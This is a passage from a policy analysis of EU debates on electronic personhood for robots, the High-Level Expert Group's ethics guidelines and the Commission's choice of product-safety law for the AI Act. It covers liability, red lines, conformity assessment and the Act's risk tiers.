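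If the robot were an electronic person with €100,000 in its account, the manufacturer would have paid in that money and would owe nothing more. The expected loss would be €1,000 a year without the sensor and €500 with it. The sensor would save €500 but cost €1,200, so the manufacturer would leave it out. People in Ben's position would then have twice as many accidents and recover a third of their losses.

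This objection applies however capable the robot is, but it is an objection to capping liability rather than to personhood itself. Parliament's option (c) would have capped the liability of manufacturers and owners who paid into a fund, and so created the same moral hazard without making the robot a person. The commentary on EUbusiness warned of moral hazard from compensation funds for a similar reason. Making a robot an electronic person would create no moral hazard if its manufacturer remained fully liable. Paragraph 59(f) did not specify whether the manufacturer would.

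Limited companies carry the same danger, and in rare cases courts deal with it by making a company's owners pay. With a new kind of legal person, judges may find no rule that lets them do this. Something like this happened with the International Tin Council, which a group of governments had set up to manage the price of tin. In 1985 the price collapsed and the Council could not pay its debts. Its creditors sued the governments, and in 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the creditors. They had dealt with the Council, which was a separate legal person, and the judges found no rule in English or international law that made its members liable for its debts.

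Electronic persons would have invited the same problem on a larger scale, because people would have had a reason to set them up to avoid liability. A company could assign its riskiest work to robots with little money and keep the profits elsewhere. A judge who looked for someone else to hold responsible might find that nobody had given the robot instructions. A human debtor who can't pay may still face other sanctions, such as prison for a serious offence, but those have no obvious effect on a machine.

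Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, warned of such liability shields in 2017 together with two legal scholars, and she has not softened her position since. In *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, Bryson (2026) argues that no artefact should have any legal personality, because nobody can build an artefact that is a peer of humans and because people can manufacture artefacts and copy them quickly. These reasons do not support so broad a conclusion, since companies have legal personality without being peers of humans.

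Copying is still a serious problem, and it would get worse with more capable machines. If one program controls 10,000 delivery robots, the law must treat it as either one person or 10,000. Ben could claim against the whole fleet's money if it were one person, but only against the account of the robot that hit him if it were 10,000. A manufacturer with a choice would choose the small accounts. Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks who is open to personhood for machines in principle, also raised copying in a different context. He told Gizmodo that legislatures should be very careful about extending things like voting rights to robots, because people can mass-produce them.

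Supporters of personhood can answer that the law could require every electronic person to hold a minimum amount of capital or, better, to carry insurance, since the capital can run out after the first accident. This would protect victims, but it removes most of the reason for having electronic persons, because the same insurance policy in the owner's name would protect Ben just as well. If the cover is too small and the new status also shields the owner, victims are worse off than they would be without it.

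Catelijne Muller, who drafted the EESC's opinion, took a similar view of criminal law. She called criminal liability for machines absurd because "there will always be a natural person to pursue", according to Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*. Prosecutors can usually find someone to investigate, but they may not be able to convict that person. Most serious crimes require intent or at least negligence, and there may be neither if a robot learned something harmful by itself. But convicting the robot instead would not deter anyone or help the victim.

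### A smaller legal status

The word "person" caused confusion in much of the public debate. Maastricht University's *Should robots be given legal personhood?* describes a public event where many of the non-lawyers assumed that legal personhood would give robots the same standing as humans. Some became more open to the idea after the lawyers explained that companies also have legal personhood. The remaining question was which problems it would solve.

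Electronic personhood might solve a problem for contracts, where it can be unclear who is bound by a deal that a program made. The German legal theorist Gunther Teubner has argued that the law should give software agents partial legal capacity for this purpose. The agents could make contracts for their owners, much as a human representative does, and the owners would be liable for the agents' mistakes as employers are for their employees'. The software would own nothing and have no rights of its own.

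Slaves in ancient Rome could make deals even though they were not legal persons. Many ran businesses with a fund called a *peculium*, which legally belonged to the master. If the slave ran up debts, creditors could sue the master, who normally had to pay only up to the value of the fund. A modern legislature could similarly let software trade and cap the liability of the person behind it without making the software a legal person, although the cap would bring back the moral hazard.

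Partial capacity avoids most of the objections to electronic persons. It gives the machine no rights to dignity or pay, it always leaves a human or a company to sue, and it doesn't depend on whether software has a mind. But it is almost the opposite of what Parliament described in paragraph 59(f), because Teubner would have the machine act and its owner pay for the damage, while Parliament wanted the robot to pay. Partial capacity also does little for Ben, who never made a contract with anyone.

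Even this more modest status would have been difficult to introduce across the EU. At the Utrecht seminar, Sybe de Vries doubted whether the EU had the power to give robots legal personality, and thought an entirely new civil law regime for them would be hard to achieve under Article 114. National law also sets most of the rules on who can represent whom in a contract.

### Consultation and official refusals

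Parliament also consulted the public on robots and AI in 2017. The consultation drew 298 responses, with 90% of respondents in favour of public regulation and 6% against, according to *Europeans Express Positive Views on AI and Robotics*, a summary of the preliminary results by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. Liability was among the top four reasons respondents gave for rules at EU level, along with data protection, values and competitiveness.

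Those figures are weak evidence of what people thought about electronic personhood. The summary lists no result on legal status, and someone who wants strict regulation of robots could support or oppose making them legal persons. The respondents had also chosen to take part, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most Europeans.

One professional body that answered the specialised questionnaire, the Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, did address legal status. It rejected legal personality for robots at least for the next 10 to 15 years, because it thought European transport and insurance law already contained the principles the EU needed and no special legal structure was necessary. Part of Nevejans's argument has the same time limit, but the Bar Council's reason would apply equally after that period.

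The Commission left electronic persons out of the AI strategy it published on 25 April 2018. In June 2019 its High-Level Expert Group on AI advised policymakers not to create legal personality for AI systems or robots. A separate group of liability experts told the Commission in November 2019 that it was not necessary to give autonomous systems legal personality. In October 2020 Parliament itself reached the same conclusion about AI systems.

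## How did the Commission respond, and what did its expert group on AI add?

When the European Parliament debated the robotics resolution on 15 February 2017, the day before the vote, the Commission responded largely by listing product laws. Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, said that EU legislation for robots already existed. He named the Machinery Directive, which set safety requirements for machines, and the General Product Safety Directive, which covered consumer goods that had no specific law of their own. He also mentioned rules on medical devices, drones and personal data.

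This barely answered Parliament's question, because the safety laws on the list might have made Anna's parcel robot less likely to knock Ben over but would not have determined who owed him €300,000. Moedas dealt with liability separately. He conceded that complex digital technology makes it hard to work out who is liable, and said the Commission was consulting on the problem and evaluating the Product Liability Directive. He also wanted tests and practical experience before a new legal framework. The published summary of his speech contains nothing on electronic persons.

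The Commission was polite about the initiative. In the European Commission's *The future of robotics and artificial intelligence in Europe* (2017), the speaker who had presented the Commission's first reaction to the committee's report at a seminar in Parliament wrote that the initiative came "at the right time". The Commission replied formally on 16 May 2017, three months after the vote, in a document that Parltrack lists as SP(2017)310. It turned down the EU robotics agency that Parliament had asked for and offered a high-level advisory body instead. The National Law Review reported that the Commission also announced initiatives on product liability and product safety, certification and insurance schemes for autonomous cars, and research funding.

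Unlike an agency, which would have had a budget and permanent staff, an advisory group costs little, and the Commission can ignore its advice. Some of the experts the Commission later appointed complained about this.

### A strategy without electronic persons

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), the strategy that Nevejans had worried about, does not mention legal personality. It gives Parliament's resolution half a sentence, noting its "wide-ranging recommendations" before turning to the EESC's opinion. So the signatories of the open letter got what they wanted, though the Commission had shown little interest in legal personality before they wrote.

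Much of the strategy is about investment. By the Commission's figures, private investment in AI in 2016 was €2.4 billion to €3.2 billion in Europe, compared with at least €12.1 billion in North America. The Commission wanted public and private spending to reach at least €20 billion by the end of 2020.

On safety, the Commission relied on the laws Moedas had listed. It wrote that the EU's framework already covered the "intended use and foreseeable (mis)use" of products when companies place them on the market, citing as examples the directives on machinery, radio equipment and general product safety, and the rules for medical devices and toys. It conceded that advanced robots may act in ways nobody envisaged when they were first put into operation. This possibility had led Parliament to raise electronic personhood, but the Commission concluded only that some existing rules might need a review.

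An evaluation of the Machinery Directive had already found that some provisions did not explicitly address aspects of new digital technologies. The Commission promised guidance on the Product Liability Directive and a report on gaps in the safety and liability rules, both by mid-2019. It published a staff paper, *Liability for emerging digital technologies* (2018), on the same day as its AI strategy.

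In *European Commission artificial intelligence plans postpone hard decisions to later* (2018), the European consumer organisation BEUC regretted that the Commission had made no clear commitment to update product-safety and liability law. BEUC criticised the Commission for moving too slowly, but it wanted changes to the same bodies of law.

The strategy also changed the subject from robots to AI. Parliament's definition of a smart robot required a physical body, while the Commission's definition of AI included pure software, such as search engines, voice assistants and face recognition. This made product-safety law a less obvious fit. The Machinery Directive is meant to prevent physical injuries, such as a parcel robot breaking someone's leg, and doesn't help a job applicant whom a program wrongly rejects. For problems such as bias and opaque decisions, the Commission planned ethics guidelines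 and asked a group of outside experts to write them.

### The expert group and its advice

The Commission called for applications in March 2018 and set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (HLEG) in June. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) reports that its members came from 28 countries and that 44% of them were women. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer at KU Leuven, coordinated the group's work at the Commission but was not a member. According to EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, the group's official task was to support the Commission's AI initiative, partly by recommending future policy. The group was therefore advising on the limits of a technology that the Commission was trying to promote.

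*No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, counts 26 industry representatives among the expert group's 52 members, including 23 from companies such as Google, Nokia, Airbus and IBM. The others came from lobby associations. The group also had four ethics specialists and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, a member of the group, complained that the software company SAP was in effect represented three times, since the group's chairman sat on SAP's supervisory board. She also complained that no academic expert on data protection had a seat.

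Smuha defended the mix by arguing that the guidelines would be voluntary, so it made sense to involve the companies that were supposed to follow them. She added that the group had to adopt its documents by consensus, which prevented any faction from imposing its views on the others. But a consensus rule can also let one faction block what the others want, and half the members came from industry.

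The group produced four documents, which the European Commission lists on its website:

- the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, published in April 2019 after more than 500 people had commented on a draft;
- 33 Policy and Investment Recommendations, published in June 2019;
- an Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, a checklist with which developers and users can assess their own systems, published in July 2020;
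- a paper from the same month on how the recommendations might work in healthcare, manufacturing and the public sector.

The second document advises on legal status. ALLAI, an organisation that three of the group's members had founded, gives the advice in its summary, *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, as "Refrain from establishing legal personality for AI systems or robots". The group thought such a status would be inconsistent with human responsibility and would create a moral hazard.

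The recommendation added little to the case against electronic persons, partly because its arguments came from people who had made them before. Catelijne Muller, a founder of ALLAI, had drafted the EESC's opinion against electronic persons two years earlier. In *Will the EU face AI's ethical, legal and political challenges*, the Catholic bishops' commission, COMECE, noted with satisfaction that it had suggested the same thing in 2017.

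The more important part of the Recommendations was the group's alternative. It advised the EU to adopt a "risk-based approach" to new AI rules, with stricter treatment for especially risky systems. *Two New Developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI* (Inside Privacy, 2019) reports that the group asked policymakers to consider making an assessment mandatory for AI that could have a significant impact on human lives. Smuha adds that the group also wanted them to consider compulsory traceability, auditability and oversight *ex ante*, meaning before anything has gone wrong. Most of these measures resembled existing safety rules for products such as toys.

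### From seven requirements to the AI Act

The Ethics Guidelines start from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The group used these to derive seven requirements for trustworthy AI, each with several parts. Technical robustness, for example, includes resistance to attack, accuracy and a fallback plan.

All seven requirements reappear in recital 27 of the AI Act as non-binding principles. Articles 9 to 15 contain the binding version, which applies only to high-risk AI systems. Article 95 encourages companies to adopt voluntary codes of conduct for other AI systems. The table shows where each requirement ended up.

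| Requirement in the 2019 Guidelines | Binding for high-risk systems | Voluntary, or left to other rules |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight (Article 14) | Wider respect for personal autonomy (recital 27) |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management (Article 9); accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | For other AI systems, codes under Article 95 |
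| Privacy and data governance | Quality and management of data (Article 10) | Privacy, mostly under data protection law |
| Transparency | Technical documentation (Article 11), automatic logs (Article 12), information for deployers (Article 13) | Telling people that they are dealing with AI, under a separate duty in Article 50 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in data (Article 10) | Diverse development teams and public participation (Article 95) |
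| Societal and environmental well-being | No matching article | Recital 27; environmental sustainability in codes under Article 95 |
| Accountability | Documentation and logs that make an audit possible (Articles 11 and 12) | Compensation, under liability law; records of ethical trade-offs, at most in codes under Article 95 |

The parts that became binding are mostly those an engineer can document or measure. No provider could show before a sale, for example, that a hiring program is good for society. But this doesn't explain every gap. The legislature left the environmental impact of high-risk systems to voluntary codes, even though electricity use is easier to measure than fairness.

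The European Commission credits the group's seven requirements with guiding its later legislation. The table makes this claim look plausible but overstates the group's influence, because EU product laws had required technical documentation and some kind of risk assessment long before 2019, and a law modelled on them would have included both anyway. The group's influence is clearer on human oversight and bias, which the rules for lifts and fireworks do not cover.

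The Guidelines also had a broader scope than Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, which cover only high-risk systems. The group addressed them to anyone who develops or professionally uses AI, including the company behind a music recommender. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, so those articles will not bind anyone until December 2027, more than eight years after the Guidelines came out.

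The group and the legislature turned "respect for human autonomy", a principle that is not testable, into human oversight measures that an inspector can check. In the Guidelines, the group narrowed the principle to oversight and described several levels, from a human who can intervene in every decision to one who decides only when and how to use the system. In its checklist, the group asks developers whether they have provided a stop button or another procedure for safely aborting an operation. Article 14 of the AI Act makes oversight a legal duty by requiring the provider to design a high-risk system so that the people in charge can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe stop.

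Suppose an employer uses a program that rejects 800 of 1,000 job applicants (all figures here are invented). An inspector can easily check whether recruiters are able to see the rejected applications and reverse a decision, but it is harder to find out whether they ever would. One way is to hide 20 obviously strong candidates among the 800. The oversight works if the recruiters reinstate 18 of them, but if they reinstate only two, they are just approving the program's decisions, even though they are able to reverse them.

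Psychologists call this habit automation bias. Article 14 mentions it, but requires only that the system enable its overseers to "remain aware" of it, which is also nearly impossible to test. The article is much more precise about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. An inspector can check the records for these confirmations, but both people might still have accepted the system's match without questioning it.

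### The dispute over red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who helped write the Guidelines, was also their best-known critic. He told Klöver and Fanta that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", meaning things nobody in Europe should do with AI. The two held workshops and drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that hide that they are AI.

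According to Metzinger, the industry representatives then pressed for the expression to be removed from the whole document, and it was, along with the word "non-negotiable". Pachl said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the industry association Digitaleurope, had made sure of it. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. On 19 March 2019, the second day of the group's last meeting before it adopted the text, a slide from Metzinger's *AI at the service of society* (2019), shown at a seminar in Parliament, read: "There are no non-negotiable Red Lines any more."

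In April he published an article calling the Guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He also wrote, in the extracts printed in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, that they were the best in the world on the subject. He called the wider problem "ethics washing". Times Higher Education reported that he described it to university leaders as companies cultivating ethical debates to delay or avoid regulation.

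Smuha replied that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, so critics who wanted binding ones were blaming the wrong people. She added that the group had stated in the text that the Guidelines were no substitute for current or future regulation, and had set up a small legal task force to remove passages that confused ethics with law. Many EU laws already applied to AI, she pointed out, and nobody had declared a moratorium on new ones. She also noted that every member had signed the document, though each had the right to write a dissenting opinion. Metzinger was among those who signed, but he could reasonably have signed a compromise he disliked.

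Metzinger overstated his case when he told Klöver and Fanta that the Guidelines no longer contained any non-negotiable ethical principles. The group wrote that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and that nobody may trade them off against other goals. It also wrote that if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the developer should not go ahead with the system in that form. But the Guidelines did lose the list of specific practices. Several of these remained under the much weaker label of "critical concerns", and a developer who reads that dignity is absolute still doesn't know whether facial recognition violates it.

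The same group soon revived the idea of red lines, recommending in June 2019 a ban on the mass scoring of individuals. ALLAI's summary lists "Define red lines" among its main points. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl, who had been on opposite sides of the argument, were jointly responsible for drafting these proposals. The AI Act later banned social scoring, restricted live facial recognition by the police in public places and required chatbots to make clear that they are machines. The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it has no counterpart to the red line on autonomous weapons.

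The EU did pass a binding law, which counts against the idea that ethics would replace regulation. It is harder to tell whether the ethics debate delayed that law. Klöver and Fanta reported that the group stopped discussing laws in November 2018 because it feared that the Guidelines would be late. That lost at least a few months, though the Commission might not have used them anyway. Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation within her first 100 days as president, but the Commission did not propose the Act until April 2021.

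Some of the group's other disputes had little to do with industry. An early draft contained a section on long-term risks, such as AI becoming conscious or intelligent enough to act independently of humans. Metzinger thought these scenarios very unlikely but wanted to keep the section. Two other academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave if it stayed. Smuha writes that members argued about this until the last hour of the last meeting, and that the two sides often did not match the interest groups. The group reduced the section to a footnote that mentions superintelligence and adds that many members considered it unrealistic. The AI Act's rules on systemic risk now cover part of this subject.

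Criticism continued after the Recommendations. In *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*, Access Now, a digital rights organisation whose policy manager Fanny Hidvegi sat on the group, called for concrete policies instead of the promotion of "trustworthy AI". Molavi (2019) questioned the group's diversity and the enforcement of its principles, and suggested the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an established alternative.

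By the spring of 2020 Metzinger had a different complaint. The Commission had published its White Paper on AI that February without waiting for the group's final results or sending its members a copy. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another ethicist in the group, called the few ethicists among its 52 members "nothing but a fig leaf". But the White Paper proposal they liked best was the conformity assessment before sale, a standard tool of product law. They objected to the Commission's plan to require it only in high-risk sectors, because software easily moves from one use to another and its risks change over time.

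## Why did the Commission choose product-safety law?

The Commission had largely settled on product-safety law by February 2020, fourteen months before it proposed the AI Act. Its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposed binding requirements for high-risk AI and a check before sale, and opened the plan to public comment. The Commission formally compared this plan with other options only in 2021, and most of those were weaker, stricter or more piecemeal versions of the same idea.

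### The White Paper's plan

In 2017 Parliament worried that a robot might learn behaviour that nobody could trace to a human. The Commission accepted that an AI product can act without following predetermined instructions, but wrote that its behaviour is "largely defined and constrained by its developers" and that humans set the goals. If that is right, it makes sense to inspect the developer's work before the product reaches anyone.

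The new requirements would apply only to high-risk AI, which the Commission defined with a two-part test. The AI had to be used in a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare, transport or energy, and the particular use also had to be risky. A program that schedules hospital appointments would not count, because its mistakes are rarely serious enough to justify a law. Recruitment and identifying people from a distance, for example by their faces, were exceptions that would be high-risk in every sector.

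The Commission thought high-risk applications would need a "prior conformity assessment," which could involve testing, inspection or certification and extend to the algorithms and training data. A developer whose data failed the check might have to retrain the system. The Commission wanted to add AI checks to the assessments that products already went through, and to create similar procedures only where none existed.

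The Commission knew that existing product-safety law fitted AI badly. The law did not clearly cover software sold by itself, and in principle it did not cover services, such as medical advice from an AI system. It also focused on the moment a product was first sold, but software can keep changing after that. The Commission chose to fill these gaps rather than try another kind of law.

### Five options

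The European Commission's *Impact Assessment*, published with the proposal on 21 April 2021, compares five options. The table gives the main reasons for the choice.

| Option | What it would have required | The Commission's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Voluntary label | Companies that wanted the label would follow common rules | Too little legal certainty, and countries might still pass their own laws |
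| 2. Separate laws | Rules for particular sectors or uses, as problems arose | Possible inconsistencies, and gaps wherever no law existed yet |
| 3. One law for high-risk AI | Binding requirements and a check before sale, plus a few bans and some transparency duties for other AI | Effective at a moderate cost |
| 3+. The same law with codes of conduct | Option 3, plus voluntary codes for other AI | Chosen, because it also let other companies earn trust without a legal burden |
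| 4. One law for all AI | The requirements of Option 3 for every AI system | Better protection, but disproportionately expensive |

The case against Option 4, which would have regulated every AI system, depended on cost. The Commission assumed that an average system cost €170,000 to develop and that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000. It called this roughly 4–5%, although its own figures give 3.5–4.1%. On its highest forecast of AI investment, regulating every system would cost about €3 billion in 2025. Regulating only high-risk systems would cost €100 million to €500 million, because the Commission expected no more than 5–15% of systems to qualify. Checking compliance could add another 2–5% of investment in high-risk AI, according to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021).

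These numbers are uncertain. The Commission admitted that it could not estimate the costs precisely before the legislature had decided which systems were high-risk. It also wrote that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce, so it could estimate the cost of the extra rules in Option 4 but not the cost of the harm they might prevent. Still, even if the estimates were far off, it would be hard to justify a full conformity assessment for a program that sorts holiday photos.

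Respondents to the public consultation on the White Paper were less convinced that the law should cover only high-risk AI; 42.5% supported this limit and 30.6% doubted it. Businesses mostly favoured the limit, while more civil society organisations opposed it than supported it.

By 2021 the Commission had dropped the sector criterion from its two-part test for high risk. It explained that a harmless program, such as document management for the courts, can operate in a risky sector, and that a risky program can operate in a sector that looks safe. The exception for recruitment had already pointed to this problem, since a hospital and a supermarket can reject applicants with the same software. The Commission instead classified AI as high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that already needed an outside assessment, or if it had one of the specific uses on a list. To draw up the list,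 the Commission started by screening 132 examples from a draft international standard.

It also borrowed an idea from the US Food and Drug Administration for handling systems that keep learning. The provider would describe in advance how the system might change, and the initial assessment would cover those changes. Any other substantial change would require a new assessment. For example, the manufacturer of Anna's parcel robot could declare that the robot will learn faster routes. The robot might then unexpectedly learn to cut close to shop doorways, and the procedure would work only if someone noticed this before the robot hit Ben.

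The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board (RSB), which reviews draft impact assessments, received this one on 23 February 2021 and let it proceed, with recommendations. But the assessment's comparison of five options is weak evidence of why the Commission chose product-safety law, because Option 3+ is close to what the Commission had proposed a year earlier. The main difference is that codes of conduct replaced the White Paper's voluntary quality label. The assessment mostly explains how much of this kind of regulation the Commission wanted. None of the options included a legal status for AI, and the Commission left liability to separate rules.

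The Commission considered using product-style assessments only for AI that threatens people's safety. For AI that mainly threatens their rights, such as a program that rejects job applicants, developers would have had to provide documentation and information, while employers and other users would have had wider duties to manage the risks.

The Commission rejected this because design decisions largely determine whether a system respects people's rights. It added that existing rights laws already bound the users of AI but didn't fully cover its producers. This is a good reason to regulate developers, since an employer who buys a hiring program can't repair its training data, but it doesn't justify doing so through conformity assessment. The law could have let rejected applicants sue the developer directly, for example, though the Commission had dropped "effective redress" from its list of possible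 requirements.

### What Parliament asked for in 2020

On 20 October 2020, Parliament made its own request under Article 225, as it had in 2017. The request was in a resolution on an ethical framework for AI, which Parliament adopted alongside another on liability. The European Parliament's *framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020), the committee report behind the resolution, starts from the premise that humans develop and use AI, and that their choices determine how far it benefits society. In 2017 Parliament had been more interested in the decisions that robots make on their own.

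The committee wanted ethical principles in binding law. It called the HLEG's principles "a good starting point" but thought they could not ensure that companies acted fairly. It asked for rules aimed particularly at high-risk technologies, a supervisory authority in every member state and coordination at EU level. It also wanted to prevent conflicting national laws and avoid unnecessary burdens on small companies. Much of this resembled the White Paper, apart from the emphasis on ethics.

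The Commission's proposal matched many of Parliament's requests:

- checks both before and after a system goes on sale;
- an EU-level body to help countries apply the rules consistently;
- a power for the Commission to update the list of high-risk uses;
- high-risk status for most of the uses Parliament had named, including recruitment, grading students and granting loans.

Parliament had also named election campaigns, taxation and autonomous military systems as high-risk, but the European Commission left them out. It answered that other existing or proposed laws dealt with the first two, and that military uses fell outside the initiative. It rejected part of Parliament's definition of the technologies to regulate because it thought the wording would cover any technology that processes data. It also preferred codes of conduct to the voluntary label that Parliament wanted for less risky AI.

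It is unclear how much of the overlap came from Parliament's influence. The White Paper appeared eight months before the resolution, and Parliament presented its request as a follow-up to the White Paper. According to the Commission, Parliament even proposed the White Paper's combination of risky sectors and risky uses. Six months after the resolution, the Commission dropped the sector part.

### Article 114 and the need for a market problem

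One explanation for the choice is that the EU has no general power to protect people from AI, but can harmonise rules for the internal market under Article 114. If this drove the decision, the Commission would probably have presented dangers to people as obstacles to trade, and looked for another treaty article when a rule did not fit Article 114.

The Commission's general objective in its impact assessment was the proper functioning of the single market, which it wanted to achieve by creating the conditions for trustworthy AI. Its limits on live facial recognition by the police have little to do with trade, so for those it added Article 16, the treaty's article on data protection, as a legal basis.

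The Commission was mostly predicting a trade problem. In the White Paper, it warned of fragmentation, citing three national examples. A German ethics commission had recommended a five-level system of regulation, Denmark had launched the prototype of a data ethics seal, and Malta had introduced voluntary certification. None of these required companies to build a different product for each country. The Commission may act under Article 114 to prevent future obstacles to trade, but the thin evidence for them suggests that trade was not its only motive.

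Article 114 helps explain why the AI Act is a market law, but the Commission could have written a very different market law under it. In 2020 the Commission had used the same article for the proposed Digital Services Act, which requires large online platforms to assess and reduce risks while they operate, without a conformity assessment before launch. Parliament had also named it in 2017 when it asked for rules on liability and insurance.

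### A template at hand

The Commission's habits explain more of the detail. Officials who started from the tools they knew would have kept standards, conformity assessment and CE marking even for software that had never needed them, and the Commission did keep them. It had answered Parliament's robotics resolution in 2017 by listing product laws, and in 2021 it wrote that the AI legislation would be "built as a New Legislative Framework (NLF) type legislation".

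The Commission also had practical reasons. It identified twelve NLF laws that the new rules would affect, including those on toys, lifts and medical devices. A manufacturer of an AI-controlled lift already had to show that the lift was safe, and could deal with the AI in the same procedure. A separate system would have meant more paperwork and possibly contradictory decisions.

That argument does not apply to hiring software, which had no such procedure to join. The Commission extended the template to it anyway and expected the provider to carry out most of the checks itself. In 2021 it assumed that a large set of the standards could be ready within three to four years, about when it expected companies would have to start complying.

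Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, point to the consequences of treating AI systems as "products rather than bureaucratic processes". In recruitment, for example, a product inspector examines the hiring program, while someone reviewing the process would also ask how the employer uses its scores and whether a rejected applicant can appeal. *The EU AI Act*, an article in the Common Market Law Review, describes the result as a hybrid of product safety and fundamental rights. It uses institutional path dependence, the idea that past choices constrain later ones, to help explain why the combination causes difficulties.

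Habit best explains the form of the law, because it accounts for features that don't follow from the other explanations. But it can't explain why the Commission wanted a new law covering all sectors. An office only following its routine could have updated the rules for machinery and toys one by one, which was roughly Option 2.

### One European market and worldwide influence

The Commission's economic ambitions help explain that wider scope. *European Artificial Intelligence Policy as Digital Single Market Making* (Krarup and Horst, 2023) argues that EU AI policy rests on the principle that free competition and data flows are compatible with ethical AI, and even reinforce it. On this view, safety rules are also a way to create a market.

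The Commission wrote in its White Paper that a lack of trust was a main factor holding back the use of AI. It reasoned that common rules would make customers trust AI, so more of them would buy it, and would let companies sell the same system throughout the EU. The CE mark was a natural choice because it already lets a manufacturer sell a toy in every member state.

Some rules do not increase both trust and sales, and the Commission's decisions in those cases reveal more about its priorities. It proposed to ban social scoring by public authorities because it would violate people's rights. But it declined to ban predictive policing or the use of AI to allocate social benefits, arguing that these systems could be useful with safeguards. It also rejected Option 4 because of the cost, although its own assessment found that this option would have protected people better. The wish for a larger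 market therefore weighed against broader restrictions, but it did not determine every decision.

The Commission also wanted to influence the rest of the world. It argued that only common action could let the EU use its regulatory power "to shape global rules and standards", and it wanted AI made in the EU to become the world's reference standard. As with other EU laws, a foreign company that wants European customers has to follow European rules, and it may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere.

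This ambition favours one prominent law over many small amendments, but that law need not be a product-safety law. The EU's data protection law influenced legislation in many countries without requiring companies to have their products assessed before sale. Product standards can also let other countries influence EU law. The European Commission noted that an agreement between the European standards body CEN and its international counterpart ISO recognises the primacy of international standards. The technical content of an EU law can therefore come partly from committees that include American and Chinese members.

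### Did the 2018 protest change anything?

The public record contains no sign that the Commission was considering electronic personhood before the experts' open letter of April 2018, which suggests that the letter did not change its course. The Commission was already pointing to product laws more than a year before the letter, and its strategy of 25 April 2018 took the same approach. When the Commission summarised the 2017 resolution in its impact assessment, it mentioned ethics, liability, standardisation and oversight, but not legal status.

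Nevejans, who feared that the strategy would include legal personality, may have known about discussions that have no public record. An official with some sympathy for the idea would also have had good reason to keep quiet after the protest. But on the available evidence, the Commission had never taken up the option that the letter ruled out.

The protest also had little effect on the choice of product-safety law because electronic personhood concerned compensation after an accident. Even if the Commission had supported personhood, it would have needed rules on what to check before a robot went on sale. In 2021 the Commission was considering strict liability for operators of some AI systems, possibly with compulsory insurance, which was close to the alternative Nevejans had recommended.

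The letter may have had more effect in Parliament, where electronic persons had survived by only 28 votes in 2017. By October 2020 Parliament no longer wanted legal personality for AI. It is hard to know how much the letter contributed, because the HLEG had since given the same advice and the 2019 election had replaced many MEPs.

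## How does the AI Act regulate AI as a product?

The AI Act of 2024 kept the basic design the Commission had proposed in 2021: a few bans, a long list of duties for high-risk AI, and very little for everything else. All the bans apply by December 2026. The high-risk duties, which take up most of the law, don't apply yet because the EU postponed them in the summer.

### Four tiers of risk

The European Commission divides AI systems into four levels of risk. The highest level consists of nine practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring, scraping the internet for photos to build facial recognition databases, and inferring employees' emotions at work. Eight of these bans took effect in February 2025.

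The ninth prohibition, in force since 2 December 2026, covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, a company may not sell a system intended to make such images, or an ordinary image generator that lacks adequate safeguards if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". This closely resembles a product-safety rule because the company has to consider misuse, just as a toy manufacturer has to consider that a toddler may put a toy in its mouth.

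High-risk systems come next, and below them are systems with transparency duties. Providers must make sure people know that a chatbot is a machine, and must put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated images. For everything else, such as spam filters, the Act requires almost nothing beyond some staff training, though companies can sign up to voluntary codes.

These levels overlap, as the legal scholar Nicolas Petit pointed out to Kaminski and Selbst. A chatbot that interviews job applicants and scores their answers is high-risk, and it must also disclose that it is a machine. General-purpose models have separate rules outside the four levels.

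### Two routes to high risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws, including those on toys, lifts and medical devices. AI counts as high-risk if it is either a product covered by these laws or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside assessment. In a lift, this would include software that decides whether the doors can close safely, but normally not software that predicts which floors will be busy. The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 law that amended the Act, excludes AI used only for convenience or performance, unless its failure would endanger someone.

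The other route is a list of uses in Annex III. It covers eight areas:

- biometrics, such as identifying people by their faces;
- critical infrastructure;
- education;
- employment;
- essential services, such as credit and public benefits;
- law enforcement;
- migration and border control;
- courts and elections.

The Commission can add uses within these eight areas by itself if they are as risky as those already listed. Adding a use outside them, even a dangerous one, would require a new law.

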